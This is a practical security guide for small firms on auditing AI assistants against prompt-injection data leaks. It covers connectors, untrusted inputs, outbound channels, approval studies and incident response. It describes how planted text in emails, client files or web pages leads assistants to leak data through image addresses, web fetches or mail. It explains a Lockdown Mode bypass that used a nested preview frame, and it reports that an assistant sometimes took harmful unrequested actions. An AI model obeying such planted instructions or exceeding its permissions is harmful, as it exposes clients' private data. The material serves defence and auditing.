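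The per-chat switch also often makes the cut fail. Someone turns the mode off to look up a current train timetable, then asks about a client in the same chat. The mode may also not apply to the version in use. The help page doesn't mention ChatGPT Work or dots, and the local version of Work comes with the desktop app formerly called Codex. The bookkeeper uses Work, so every channel in that row should keep its old entry until a test shows that the channel has closed.

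### The preview that got around it

In November 2026, the security firm Check Point disclosed a way to get data out of ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode on. The method used a convenience feature that shows a working preview of a web page inside the chat when ChatGPT writes the page's code. OpenAI had added the feature in February, the same month it announced Lockdown Mode.

OpenAI had anticipated some of the danger. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the preview ran inside two nested frames, which kept it away from the user's cookies and stored data. If the page tried to load something from outside or open a new window, ChatGPT asked the user first. But it did this by replacing the browser's command for opening windows with its own version, and the frames' underlying permissions still allowed pop-ups. The researchers created another frame inside the preview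 and used the original command from there. The new window opened outside both the nested frames and Lockdown Mode.

In one of ChatGPT's desktop apps, the attack needed no click, but in a web browser the victim first had to click inside the preview. The researchers built a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share) that sent chat messages to their server while the victim was talking to it. An attack could also start from a crafted prompt or a shared chat, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

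OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, about seven weeks before the disclosure. Check Point retested and confirmed the fix (Duggan, 2026, *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*). A different flaw in the same preview feature had let Parameter Labs take over accounts.

An auditor couldn't have found the fault in the frames, but could have noticed that previews were missing from OpenAI's list, which covered browsing, images, research, agents, Canvas, apps and downloads. So when you turn on any protective mode, it helps to go through the product's features and mark as "open" each one that the maker doesn't say the mode restricts. The auditor could also have listed custom GPTs made by strangers as an untrusted input and stopped using them for private work.

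The repaired flaw isn't a good reason to leave Lockdown Mode off. The mode still closes several exits that are open by default, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. For someone who handles level 3 data and can manage without live web access, it is probably the best single change available in ChatGPT.

### Separate sessions and accounts

If you can't give up a data source or an exit, you can keep outsiders' text away from them by doing web research in a session with no private sources and using another session, without web access, for private files.

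In Claude, you can switch connectors on or off for each conversation by selecting "+" and then "Connectors". It's best to leave off any connector the session doesn't need, because Claude can bring in a connected app when it seems relevant to the request, even if you don't mention it.

Memory can undo the separation. In Cowork's cloud sessions, Claude starts with what it remembers from the user's chats, and Anthropic notes that what comes up in a Cowork task carries back to chat. Users can prevent this for a single task by turning off "Memory" in the "+" menu before they send the first message, since they can't change the setting after the task starts.

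A separate account for research is safer because you don't have to set it up correctly every time. It has no connectors, no shared folders and its own memory. You may have to pay for a second subscription. The account should also have its own browser profile, so that an assistant working in that browser can't use websites you're signed in to in your usual profile.

Mail is harder to separate because strangers' messages and private correspondence arrive in the same mailbox. A firm can publish one address for enquiries and connect the assistant only to that mailbox, while clients and staff use another. The assistant can then draft replies to strangers but can't look up a client's history, though the firm may have wanted it for those lookups. The separation also weakens when a client writes to the wrong address.

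To check both directions, you can mention a canary phrase in the private session and ask about it in the research session, then do the reverse with a different phrase. Neither session should have access to the other's phrase. Even a perfect result doesn't cover what you carry across yourself, but you can limit this by writing down the two figures you need instead of pasting in the whole web page.

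### Connectors that can only read

An attacker can't use a connector to send, share or edit anything if the connector lacks those permissions. You lose little by removing them, since the assistant can still write a reply for you to copy and send. But a read-only mail connector still gives the assistant both private data and text from strangers, so any other way to send data out of the session completes the path.

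ChatGPT and Claude divide the controls differently:

| | Claude | ChatGPT, personal or self-serve Business | ChatGPT, managed workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping write actions | "Blocked", for one tool or a whole group | Lockdown Mode, where the action conflicts with it | The administrator doesn't enable them |
| Asking first | "Needs approval" | "Always ask" and the looser settings in the inventory | Depends on the workspace's settings |
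| Who can undo the limit | The user, unless an owner set it for the organisation | The user, even for a single chat | An administrator, or an owner for the Lockdown Mode role |

Setting the whole write and delete group to "Blocked" in a Claude connector's list of tools makes the connector read-only, according to a training course from Anthropic. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can do this for everyone under Organization settings > Connectors, on the connector's Tools tab, and members can't override it. File transfers through connectors are off by default on those plans, and owners can leave them off.

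The same questions apply to Gemini, Copilot and any other assistant: can you block one action, which versions of the product does the block cover, and who can lift it? If you can't find such a control, you can restrict the permissions of the account behind the connector. In Microsoft 365, removing an employee's access to a folder also removes Copilot's.

The bookkeeper could use account permissions to stop ChatGPT from commenting in the client folder. The bookkeeper shares the folder with a second Google account as a "Viewer" and connects that account to ChatGPT instead of the one that owns the folder. Google will then reject any comment or edit, whichever buttons ChatGPT shows. Separate folders for the six clients would not have been enough if ChatGPT could read and comment in all of them, because an instruction planted in one client's file could still make it copy another client's figures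 into a comment in that file. Even with the viewer account, ChatGPT might create a new file in that account and share it, so the bookkeeper should test that too.

*Claude* (Hartherz, 2026), a note for programmers, describes three ways that limits on Claude's connectors can fail. A new connection starts with full permissions, so a connector can write data until someone changes the setting. The limits apply to the Claude website and desktop app, but not to Claude Code when it runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands). In auto mode, "Needs approval" counts as permission, so "Blocked" is safer for anything you never want Claude to do.

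Connectors can also gain new abilities after you approve them. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude's Gmail connector can send mail and its Drive connector can share, move and delete files. Claude asks before these Drive actions by default. An audit entry from before the change may not list either connector as an outbound channel, though both now are. A dated screenshot of each connector's tool list makes additions easy to spot.

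You can check a limit by asking the assistant to email your second address, share a test file with that address and delete another test file. The sent folder and the file store are more reliable evidence of what happened than the assistant's reply. The test is worth repeating in every version of the assistant you use.

### Requiring approval

Requiring approval blocks an action until a person agrees, so the protection depends on people refusing dangerous actions. The best evidence on how well this works is the study in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published it on August 7, 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company had hired the testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Approving the command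 did no damage because the vendor had changed only the displayed text.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. According to Anthropic, testers had approved 800 of those and stopped six others that auto mode would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110, so adding a person to the automatic check would have made almost no difference in this study.

The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

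Anthropic had a product decision to justify. The testers' own files were not at risk, and people may check a request more carefully when it involves their own bank. A programmer's command is also harder to judge than "Send this file to this address", so people may well refuse email requests more often. But a safeguard that fails six times in seven on clearly dangerous requests would have to improve a great deal before it could protect level 3 data.

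scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game, played 40,000 times, in which players approved or rejected commands. They still did poorly, but they did better than Anthropic's testers, probably because looking for threats was the point of the game. Some of their mistakes came from missing information. For example, one command read a settings file that is harmless on many computers but contains access keys on others, and players couldn't tell from the request which kind it was.

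The same pattern appears in real use. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the kinds of work they were doing may explain part of the gap.

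#### Fewer and better requests

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people read a request more closely when it comes once and describes the whole job. But many rejected plans are probably just not what the user wanted, so the gap doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

You can reduce the number of approval requests by blocking the actions you never need and letting the assistant read your own files and mail without asking. It would then need your approval only to send, share, delete, pay, publish or open a web page, since opening a page can also send data out. If 45 of your 50 daily requests are to open your own files, you'll have five left to read properly. Because the assistant can then read private data without your noticing, this setup is suitable only for a session where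 you have closed off the ways data can leave without your approval.

The remaining approval requests are more useful if you first ask the assistant for a plan that names every recipient, file and website. A planted instruction may have influenced the plan, so it needs checking against what you asked for before you approve it. With the plan open, you can then compare each approval request with it, starting with the address and the attachments, since an attacker can make the message itself look ordinary. An address that appears in neither the plan nor what you asked for is grounds for refusing.

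It is better to approve one action at a time when the assistant offers that choice. Claude's Chrome extension offers "Allow this action" and "Always allow actions on this site". Anthropic calls the first option the safest. The second may also cover a page on the same site that a stranger has written.

People often turn off permission checks themselves. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point skipped the checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The audit should list these standing permissions and remove any that nobody can explain.

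You can check that approval works by refusing a test message and looking in the sent folder to confirm that it didn't go out. It's harder to check whether you review requests carefully, but you can tally how many you get and how many you refuse over a week. If you approved 200 and refused none, they may all have been fine, but you can't assume you would have noticed a bad one.

#### When software decides instead

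Auto mode saves people from these interruptions, but it doesn't turn approval into a fixed rule. According to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a training course on Claude, the actions of a connector marked "Always allow" go ahead in manual mode, while in auto mode only reading does, and Claude decides whether writing and deleting go ahead.

Claude Code has two kinds of refusal that look alike in a settings list. According to Anthropic, a "deny rule" names a tool or command and blocks it in every mode, even when the user has turned off all other permission checks. A "hard deny" in auto mode covers a type of action, such as sending secrets outside the company. Auto mode never approves an action it recognises as that type, but it may fail to recognise one, so a hard deny is a good filter rather than a guarantee. A deny rule is the better choice when you can name exactly what to block.

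### Telling the assistant to ignore instructions

The easiest fix is a standing instruction to treat emails, files and web pages only as information. It works only if the model follows it, and the model receives the instruction in the same stream as the attacker's text. Some makers add a similar warning automatically. For example, when Claude Code's screening detects a possible planted instruction in a web page or file, it adds a warning to the text that Claude receives.

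Such a warning may help and is easy to add, but it shouldn't change any entry in the audit. You can compare results with and without it using the altered lunch time from the earlier tests, though only a large difference would mean much. The warning also applies only in the product where you typed it, and a colleague's assistant won't have it.

### Recording the result

Run the same test before and after each change, and write both results in the change log with what remains open. The bookkeeper's log might look like this:

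| Path | Change | Before | After | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333, email to password resets to image address | Reset links go to a mailbox with no assistant | ChatGPT found a test reset message | All 6 accounts use the new mailbox | Client letters in Gmail, so the path is now 233 |
| 323, web page to tax portal to web fetch | Cleared the portal's cookies and removed the saved login | ChatGPT opened the account page | Login page in 5 of 5 runs | Nothing, until the bookkeeper signs in there again |
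| 213, client's file to other clients' files to comment | Connected Drive through a viewer account | ChatGPT added a comment | Google refused in 5 of 5 runs | ChatGPT can create a new file and share it |

The first and third paths stay on the ranked list because the changes only reduced them. The second also stays, marked "cut" with the date, since one login would restore it. If a cut makes a task so awkward that someone is likely to undo it, the list should include that too, and a different cut is worth considering. The bookkeeper may accept signing in to the tax portal by hand four times a year, but probably not opening every client letter without help.

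## Running and repeating the audit in a small team

In a team, several people's assistants can often open the same files, and an attacker needs to exploit only the least protected assistant. Suppose five people share a folder of client contracts. Four use assistants that can't load outside images or open web pages, but the fifth has connected the folder to an assistant that can do both. The contracts can leak through that assistant, however careful the other four people are.

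Willison pointed out that in the attack on Notion's agent, any user who asked for a summary of an innocent-looking PDF could expose the whole team's private data. Notion also left it to individual users to connect services such as Gmail and GitHub, and he thought they were unlikely to understand the danger.

An inventory with one row per assistant makes it hard to see all the ways a shared source could leak, because a contracts folder shared by five assistants appears in five rows. A team needs a second sheet with one row per shared source, listing every assistant that can read it and every way data can leave those assistants. Labels for untrusted inputs also apply to the whole team. If one colleague saves web pages in the shared folder, the folder becomes an "anyone can write it" source for everyone's assistant.

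Personal accounts are outside the team's control. The settings in a ChatGPT Business workspace don't apply to an employee's private ChatGPT account, even if the employee has connected it to the office Google Drive. You can find that connection in the office Google account's list of linked apps. But if the employee downloaded a contract and uploaded it by hand, the upload won't appear in any list of connections, and you will probably learn of it only by asking.

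### Who keeps the list

One person should own the audit record, though each colleague is still responsible for their own rows in it. The owner needs the administrator logins and the authority to have a connector removed, but doesn't need technical training. A second person should be able to disconnect any assistant when the owner is away.

Few small firms have a specialist for this. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK survey of 2,112 businesses, asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In firms with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of these people had an IT role, and they were usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. In firms with 10 to 49 employees, the person was most often the office manager.

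Among businesses that used AI or were considering it, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, so the figures may have improved since. The survey left out sole traders.

The list owner shouldn't check their own rows. In a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, 59% used AI tools their company hadn't approved, but 93% of executives and senior managers did, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Two partners can check each other's rows.

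### How common unapproved tools are

Surveys differ in what they count, but they all find that unapproved use is common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. ("Shadow AI" is the usual name for such tools.)

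Providing an approved assistant does not stop people from using personal ones for work. The research firm Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Among employees whose company gave them AI tools, 88% also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time, Dynamic Business reported.

The largest academic study is an older survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne conducted with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. The university's summary, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, reports that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools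 from their employer.

Much of this use isn't deliberate disobedience. Only 40% of employees in the Melbourne survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Even where one exists, staff may not know what it says. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people asked about the company's AI policy, 41 knew of none and 18 were unclear on the details. Frequent users were hardly better informed, with 31 of 36 giving one of those two answers. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, since the sample came from one company and included only people who were available and willing to talk, though software workers might be expected to know such rules better than most.

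Managers' estimates of AI use are a poor substitute for asking staff. In the official UK survey, only 21% of businesses said they had adopted any AI tools, and 45% said AI was not relevant to them. This doesn't directly contradict the 71% figure, because most businesses are tiny and most employees work for larger ones. Still, some of the managers who called AI irrelevant probably have staff who use it every week.

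### Asking colleagues

People hide their AI use partly because they are embarrassed. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* notes that some people consider it cheating or fear looking lazy or less capable. They may also fear losing a useful tool. Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, told HR Grapevine (2025) that people hide what they're doing if employers prohibit generative AI.

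Before asking colleagues to list their tools, the list owner should say that nobody will get into trouble for anything they list. The owner should also say that people can keep any tool that isn't plainly dangerous while the team looks for safer replacements. The promise has to hold, because a colleague who loses a tool the day after mentioning it will not mention the next one. It also helps if the most senior person shares their own list first, including anything embarrassing.

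An anonymous survey doesn't work well here. Four people can usually guess who wrote what, and the inventory needs a name for every row anyway. A private conversation of about 20 minutes is better. Verì's interviewer asked for a recent concrete task, which is easier to answer than "Do you use unapproved AI?" and doesn't sound like an accusation. Verì did not check the answers against any records, so the study doesn't show that this question gets more truthful replies. These questions follow the same approach:

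- What was the last piece of work you used an AI tool for?
- Which account and which device did you use?
- What did you paste in, upload or connect?
- Which other tools have you tried this year, even once?
- Which of them would you miss most?

Researchers sometimes get around embarrassment by asking about other people. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* describes a study in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, those students mostly pointed to shame and worries about seeming incompetent. Some of the gap may also come from students overestimating their peers' use.

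In a team of four, a question about colleagues' habits sounds like a request to inform on them. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on how people misreport to look good, warns that techniques meant to reduce such misreporting can confuse people or make a subject seem more sensitive. It is gentler to start by asking what people in the same line of work use AI for, and then ask the direct questions.

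In the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that staff may also overstate their AI use where employers want them to use it, and the researcher Alex Imas agrees that context matters. Opening the settings page together corrects both overstatement and understatement, and shows you the permissions to copy into the inventory.

After the conversations, the team can write a one-page rule that names the product to use for each sensitivity level. Nguyen (2026) warns in *How to conduct an AI agent security audit* that a rule that is too strict will drive people back to tools nobody can see. To check that the rule is understood, the team can ask each colleague which assistant they would use for a payroll question.

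### What published checklists cover

Several organisations publish free guidance that a small firm can follow. The table compares four examples with the main parts of this audit.

| Guidance | Data sources | Untrusted inputs | Outbound channels | Testing | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, for small businesses | Partly: what staff may share, and where the maker stores it | Partly: explains prompt injection, but has no checklist item on it | No | No | Partly: "regularly", in the text only |
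| Own Your Online, AI and data security checklist | Partly: what staff may share | No | No | No | No |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, on assistants and agents | Yes | Yes | Partly: approval before sending email | No | No |
| Zapier's audit guide | Yes | Yes | Partly: lists actions and limits outputs | Partly: prompts that reveal odd behaviour | Yes, without an interval |

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business council. Its nine checklist items mostly cover the assistant's maker and the firm's staff, including who owns the data, whether the maker trains models on it and whether employees have had training. They suit a firm choosing a chatbot, but a firm could complete all nine and still have an assistant that reads email from strangers and loads images from any website.

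New Zealand's Own Your Online has a shorter checklist for AI and data security, with three items: knowing what information is safe to share, having a policy, and training all staff. A team could complete it in a morning. It covers direct disclosure, which prompt-injection checks don't.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance comes closest to covering the risk this audit addresses. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of connectors, give agents read-only access where possible, and treat all web pages, emails, documents and tickets from outside as untrusted. It also covers planted memories. Its advice to teach staff to recognise phrases such as "ignore instructions" is weaker, because the EchoLeak email contained no such phrase.

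Nguyen's guide is the only one of the four that sets out an audit step by step. Nguyen starts by mapping what triggers each automated task, what data enters it and what the task does, then recommends removing unused connections and reviewing everything on a recurring schedule. Zapier sells automation software, and the guide presents Zapier's features as the solution at most steps, but the map is useful with any product.

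None of the four checklists includes looking for leaks through channels that seem only to fetch something, such as images and web searches, or planting harmless data to see where it turns up. A team that has already completed one can keep the results and add those two checks. The Australian items about the maker are also worth adding to this audit, which has little on how to choose a supplier.

Small teams can use newer advice from the UK's NCSC without a security department, although much of it is written for larger organisations. In May 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to decide who owns an agent before deploying it and to start with small trials of clearly defined tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A small team could, for example, let one person connect a new agent to one folder for a month.

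CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reported that the NCSC later issued interim advice while it worked on formal guidance. A small firm's version of an emergency shutdown is a sheet of paper that lists, for each assistant, where to stop it and where to disconnect it. The NCSC's September advice on unapproved tools recommends reducing their use through open discussion, since no organisation can block every AI tool.

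### When to repeat the audit

Some events immediately make part of the record wrong, so it is better to recheck the affected rows right away than to wait for a scheduled date.

| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a connector | All three lists for that assistant, and the sheet of shared sources |
| A product gains a new mode | Whether the mode needs its own row, and every outbound channel in it |
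| A maker changes a default | The setting in each colleague's account, and every path that relied on it |
| Someone joins | The tools they bring with them, and the folders they can now open |
| Someone leaves | Connections and scheduled tasks they set up, shared passwords, and work files in their private accounts |
| Someone reports a flaw | Every row with that product, and other products with the same way in or out |

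People leaving the team take more work than people joining it. Closing an employee's office account doesn't remove a client's details from the memory of their personal AI assistant. The team should ask the person to delete the material before their last day, but it can't check that they did. A connector that the person set up for everyone may also keep running under their name.

After a report of a flaw, the team should find out whether the maker has fixed it and whether users have to install anything. If the flaw is still open and involves level 3 data, the team should disconnect the data source until the fix arrives. If the maker has fixed it, the channel should stay on the list as "blocked".

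#### A changed default

Claude Code shows how a default can change differently for people in the same team. Earlier in 2026, auto mode was an optional research preview for Team users, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14.

The effect depended on each user's earlier choices. People who had never chosen a mode got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had chosen a different default might see a one-time prompt about switching. Nothing changed for people who had pinned a default, or for a team whose administrator had set one. Three colleagues with the same subscription could therefore have had different settings on August 15, while the audit still had only one entry, "asks first: yes".

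Auto mode also suspends very broad standing permissions, such as one that lets Claude run any Python program. These permissions stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, which takes one keyboard shortcut. An auditor who tests only in auto mode would therefore miss their effect. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about 48% of active users of the terminal version had a permission that broad.

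After this change, the list owner should check the mode in every colleague's account and replace "asks first" with "software decides" where it applies. Any path that got a 1 because a person had to approve the action now gets a 3, with a note that an automatic check applies. The higher score means only that the path no longer depends on somebody clicking "Allow", not that auto mode is worse. A Team administrator can set one default for everyone so that the audit entry stays accurate for the whole team.

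#### Intervals and time

No study shows how often a small team should repeat this audit, so the figures below are a judgement for a team of about five. The pace of product changes gives some guidance. Between July and December 2026, four changes to ChatGPT alone affected the inventory, and a team that checked once a year could have missed them all for months.

| When | What to do | List owner | Each colleague |
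|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | Every step | 2 days | 90 minutes |
| Monthly | Read the makers' release notes and look for new connections | 20 minutes | None |
| Every three months | Update the lists, repeat the tests on the highest paths and confirm that the cuts still hold | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Yearly, in place of one quarterly check | Start the lists afresh, with new conversations | 1 day | 45 minutes |
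| After an event in the table above | Recheck the affected rows | 30 to 60 minutes | As needed |

After the first year, this takes the list owner about 21 hours a year, plus time spent on events. Some teams could do less. In the official UK survey, the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach was £0, and only the most expensive 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. Those figures cover all the breaches firms noticed, mostly phishing, so they are weak evidence of what a stolen set of client files would cost. A team with only level 1 data could drop the quarterly checks, but one that holds medical letters or payroll should keep them.

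### After a suspected leak

A suspicion might come from a canary alert, a message in the sent folder that nobody remembers writing, or a client who asks about an odd email. The first three steps are worth taking before anyone is sure, because checking a false alarm takes perhaps an hour. In the UK survey, only 21% of firms with fewer than ten employees had a formal plan for such incidents. The steps below fit on one page, which should be printed in case the team has to disconnect its file store.

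1. Stop the session. Use the assistant's own stop button, because closing the tab may not end the task, as the CoSnitch attack showed. Pause scheduled tasks and any agent that keeps working on its own.
2. Preserve the records. Take screenshots of the chat, the list of steps and the connector settings, and write down the time and what people noticed. Save the suspicious email or file where no assistant can read it. Don't delete the chat or ask the assistant to explain itself, since that would restart the session.
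3. Revoke the connector's access, both in the assistant and in the connected service. Clear the assistant's signed-in websites as well. Then look in the mailbox and file store for new forwarding rules, share links and guests, which can keep sending data after the assistant has stopped.
4. Change exposed passwords and access keys, starting with the mailbox that receives password resets. Include any that were in files or messages the assistant could open. Use a device the assistant doesn't control, and sign out all other sessions.
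5. Work out what was reachable. Begin with everything in the assistant's inventory row, then use the records to mark what it opened and what it sent.
6. Tell the people affected, including colleagues whose files were in a shared folder. Say what data was involved, when it happened, what you have done and what they should do. If the mailbox may be compromised, phone them.
7. Check your legal duties to report, along with any duties in client contracts and insurance policies.

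If data is still leaking, the team should revoke access before taking screenshots. It should also revoke access before changing passwords, because a stolen access token can keep working after a password change.

The fifth step is usually the hardest, because logs rarely show what reached an outsider. If the records are incomplete, the team should assume that the assistant could have leaked everything it could reach, and tell people that it doesn't know exactly what was taken. With an accurate inventory, the team won't have to extend this assumption to all of the firm's data.

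Legal duties come last in the list because they depend on whose data was involved, but somebody should look up the reporting deadline on the first day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, set a limit of 72 hours after an organisation becomes aware of a reportable breach, and the regulator's website will have the current rule. In Australia, notifiable breaches go to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, and in New Zealand to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Both countries' cyber security agencies take reports of attacks separately. The Australian Signals Directorate advises contacting an AI product's maker first about problems with the product.

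Uploading personal data to an AI system can be a reportable breach even when no attacker is involved. In early 2025, a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded names, contact details and health records of people in a government program to an AI system. The Australian guidance classes this as a notifiable data breach.

Insurance is easy to forget under pressure. In the UK survey, 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had any cyber cover, even though the person answering was the one most responsible for cyber security. Writing the policy number and the insurer's phone number on the response sheet takes a few minutes.

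The team can reconnect the assistant after clearing any planted text from its memory and saved files, closing the path the data took, and repeating the test to confirm that it no longer leaks data. If the records don't show how the data got out, the private source stays disconnected and the team treats every open channel in that row as a possible cause.

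## A complete audit of a four-person firm

This example uses an invented bookkeeping firm with two partners, a payroll clerk and an office manager. All four use the same AI assistant, which they have connected to the firm's Gmail mailbox, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The assistant is also invented, so the firm can find every setting it needs, but users of a real product may not. The office manager is responsible for the audit record and sets aside two days for the first audit.

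### The inventory

In private conversations, everyone mentions only the office's AI assistant. The office manager then checks the apps linked to the firm's Google account and finds a second AI assistant with permission to read the Drive. One partner had opened a personal account with it in January, when the office assistant reached its usage limit just before a filing deadline, and had since forgotten it. *Token Limits Are Creating a Shadow AI Problem for Accounting Firms* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that staff at real firms often turn to free consumer tools when the approved one reaches its usage limit.

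| | Office assistant | Partner's personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Used by | All four people, daily | One partner, last in January |
| Connectors | Gmail: read and send. Calendar: read and write. Drive: read only | Drive: read only |
| Private data sources | Mailbox (level 3), Drive (3), calendar (2), memory (2) | Drive (3), memory (2) |
| Asks before sending | No, software decides | Cannot send |
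| Owner | Office manager | The partner |
| Checked | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |

The mailbox is at level 3 because it receives password resets. The Drive is also at level 3, because it holds payroll files and copies of passports. Both memories contain clients' names and remarks about those clients, such as which ones pay late.

The forgotten account can read payroll files, which is a good reason to disconnect it immediately. The partner instead agrees to leave it connected but unopened for two days so that the office manager can record what it could do. A firm that disconnected it immediately would lose only that record.

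### Ways in and ways out

The office manager lists four untrusted inputs. Two of them also reach the personal account.

| Untrusted input | Label | Who can write it | Which assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound mail, with attachments | Anyone | Any sender | Office |
| Invitations | Anyone | Anyone who has the firm's address | Office |
| Client files | Known people | 38 clients who upload to the Drive | Both |
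| Web pages | Anyone | Site owners and people who post there | Both |

Every audit needs to recheck whether the assistant can read attachments. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* said that Claude could see details about a Gmail attachment but not its content. The current version says Claude can open attachments of up to about 12 MB. A firm that audited Claude before the change would have recorded that it could not read the text inside a stranger's PDF.

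The list of outbound channels has five entries.

| Outbound channel | Office assistant | Personal account | Who could receive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent mail | Open | Absent | Anyone with an email address |
| Web fetches | Open | Open | Any site |
| Search queries | Open | Open | The search company, perhaps other sites |
| Images loaded in an answer | Open | Open | Any site that hosts an image |
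| Invitations | Open | Absent | Any guest |

The office manager nearly left search queries out of the audit because the staff only use search to look up tax rules. But an assistant chooses its own search terms and may draw on private material to do so. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, ChatGPT can use information from connectors to inform its web searches. If the payroll clerk asks about the penalty for a client's late return, the client's name could end up in the query even without an attacker.

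The Drive connectors are read-only, so neither assistant can share a file or save one to Drive. The office manager marks those channels "blocked" and leaves them out of the count.

### Ninety-two candidate paths

Multiplying each assistant's three lists gives the number of candidate paths:

`Office assistant: 4 sources × 4 inputs × 5 channels = 80`

`Personal account: 2 sources × 2 inputs × 3 channels = 12`

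The total is 92. The two assistants share the Drive, but neither can write to it, so neither can use it to pass text or data to the other.

The office manager groups similar paths and scores them for harm, placing the text and the person's part. These three show the range:

| Score | Assistant | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | Office | A stranger's email makes the assistant put a password-reset link from the mailbox into an image address. |
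| 313 | Office | One client's file makes the assistant put other clients' payroll figures into the address of a web page. |
| 222 | Personal account | A web page makes the assistant reveal what its memory holds through the pages it opens. |

The email path resembles a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant, that Willison describes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In January 2026, researchers showed that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email could make the assistant send out the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in an image request, so an attacker needed only a form of their own to collect the messages. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. An auditor could have found this path the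 same way as EchoLeak's.

The payroll path gets a 1 for placing the text because only clients can upload files, but a 3 for the person's part because the staff ask about client files every day. The memory path works like the attack that used a coffee-shop website to get users' details out of Claude. It gets a 2 for the person's part because the partner would have to start using the old account again.

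### A harmless test

The office manager tests the image channel first because the top path depends on it. The test uses a canary web address and no private data.

Opening the address in a browser produces an alert, which confirms that the canary works. The office manager then starts a new chat in the office assistant and asks it to display the picture at a second canary address. An alert arrives within a minute, even though the answer shows only a broken-image symbol. Two more runs, each with a new chat and a new address, give the same result. The alerts from all three runs show the office's internet address, so the browser probably made the requests while displaying the answers.

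| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant displays a picture from a canary address | Alert in 3 of 3 runs | Alert in 0 of 3 runs |
| Office manager opens the address in a browser | Alert | Alert |

The office manager doesn't test whether the assistant would obey a stranger's email, because the firm assumes that it sometimes will.

The office manager could learn little about a model's behaviour from three runs, but can learn more about a fixed setting, which should work the same way each time. Three runs could still fail to expose a hole like Superhuman's, so the office manager blocks all outside images rather than allowing those from approved sites.

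### From 92 paths to 12

The firm first moves web research to a separate account with no connectors and with memory switched off. Staff can look up tax rules there but must not enter client information. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises removing or changing personal details before using an AI application, so that nobody can link the text to a person. This is essential in the research account, because pasting in a single client letter would create 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 paths, from web pages through the letter to the three web channels.

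The office assistant can then work without web access. Switching it off removes web pages from the assistant's inputs, and web fetches and search queries from its channels, which leaves 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 paths. Blocking outside images reduces the number to 24. Blocking calendar changes, which stops the assistant from sending invitations, reduces it to 12.

The last change to the office assistant lets it write messages but not send them. The count stays the same, because data can still leave in a message that a person sends. But the last digit of every remaining path drops to 1, from as high as 3.

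A firm that uses Claude could make the same change. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists separate tools for drafting, sending, replying and forwarding, so an owner can keep the first and block the rest. The owner should also block the tool that creates mail filters, because a Gmail filter can forward messages automatically. Blocking these tools is safer than leaving them on "Needs approval", which Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* gives as the default for tools that write or delete.

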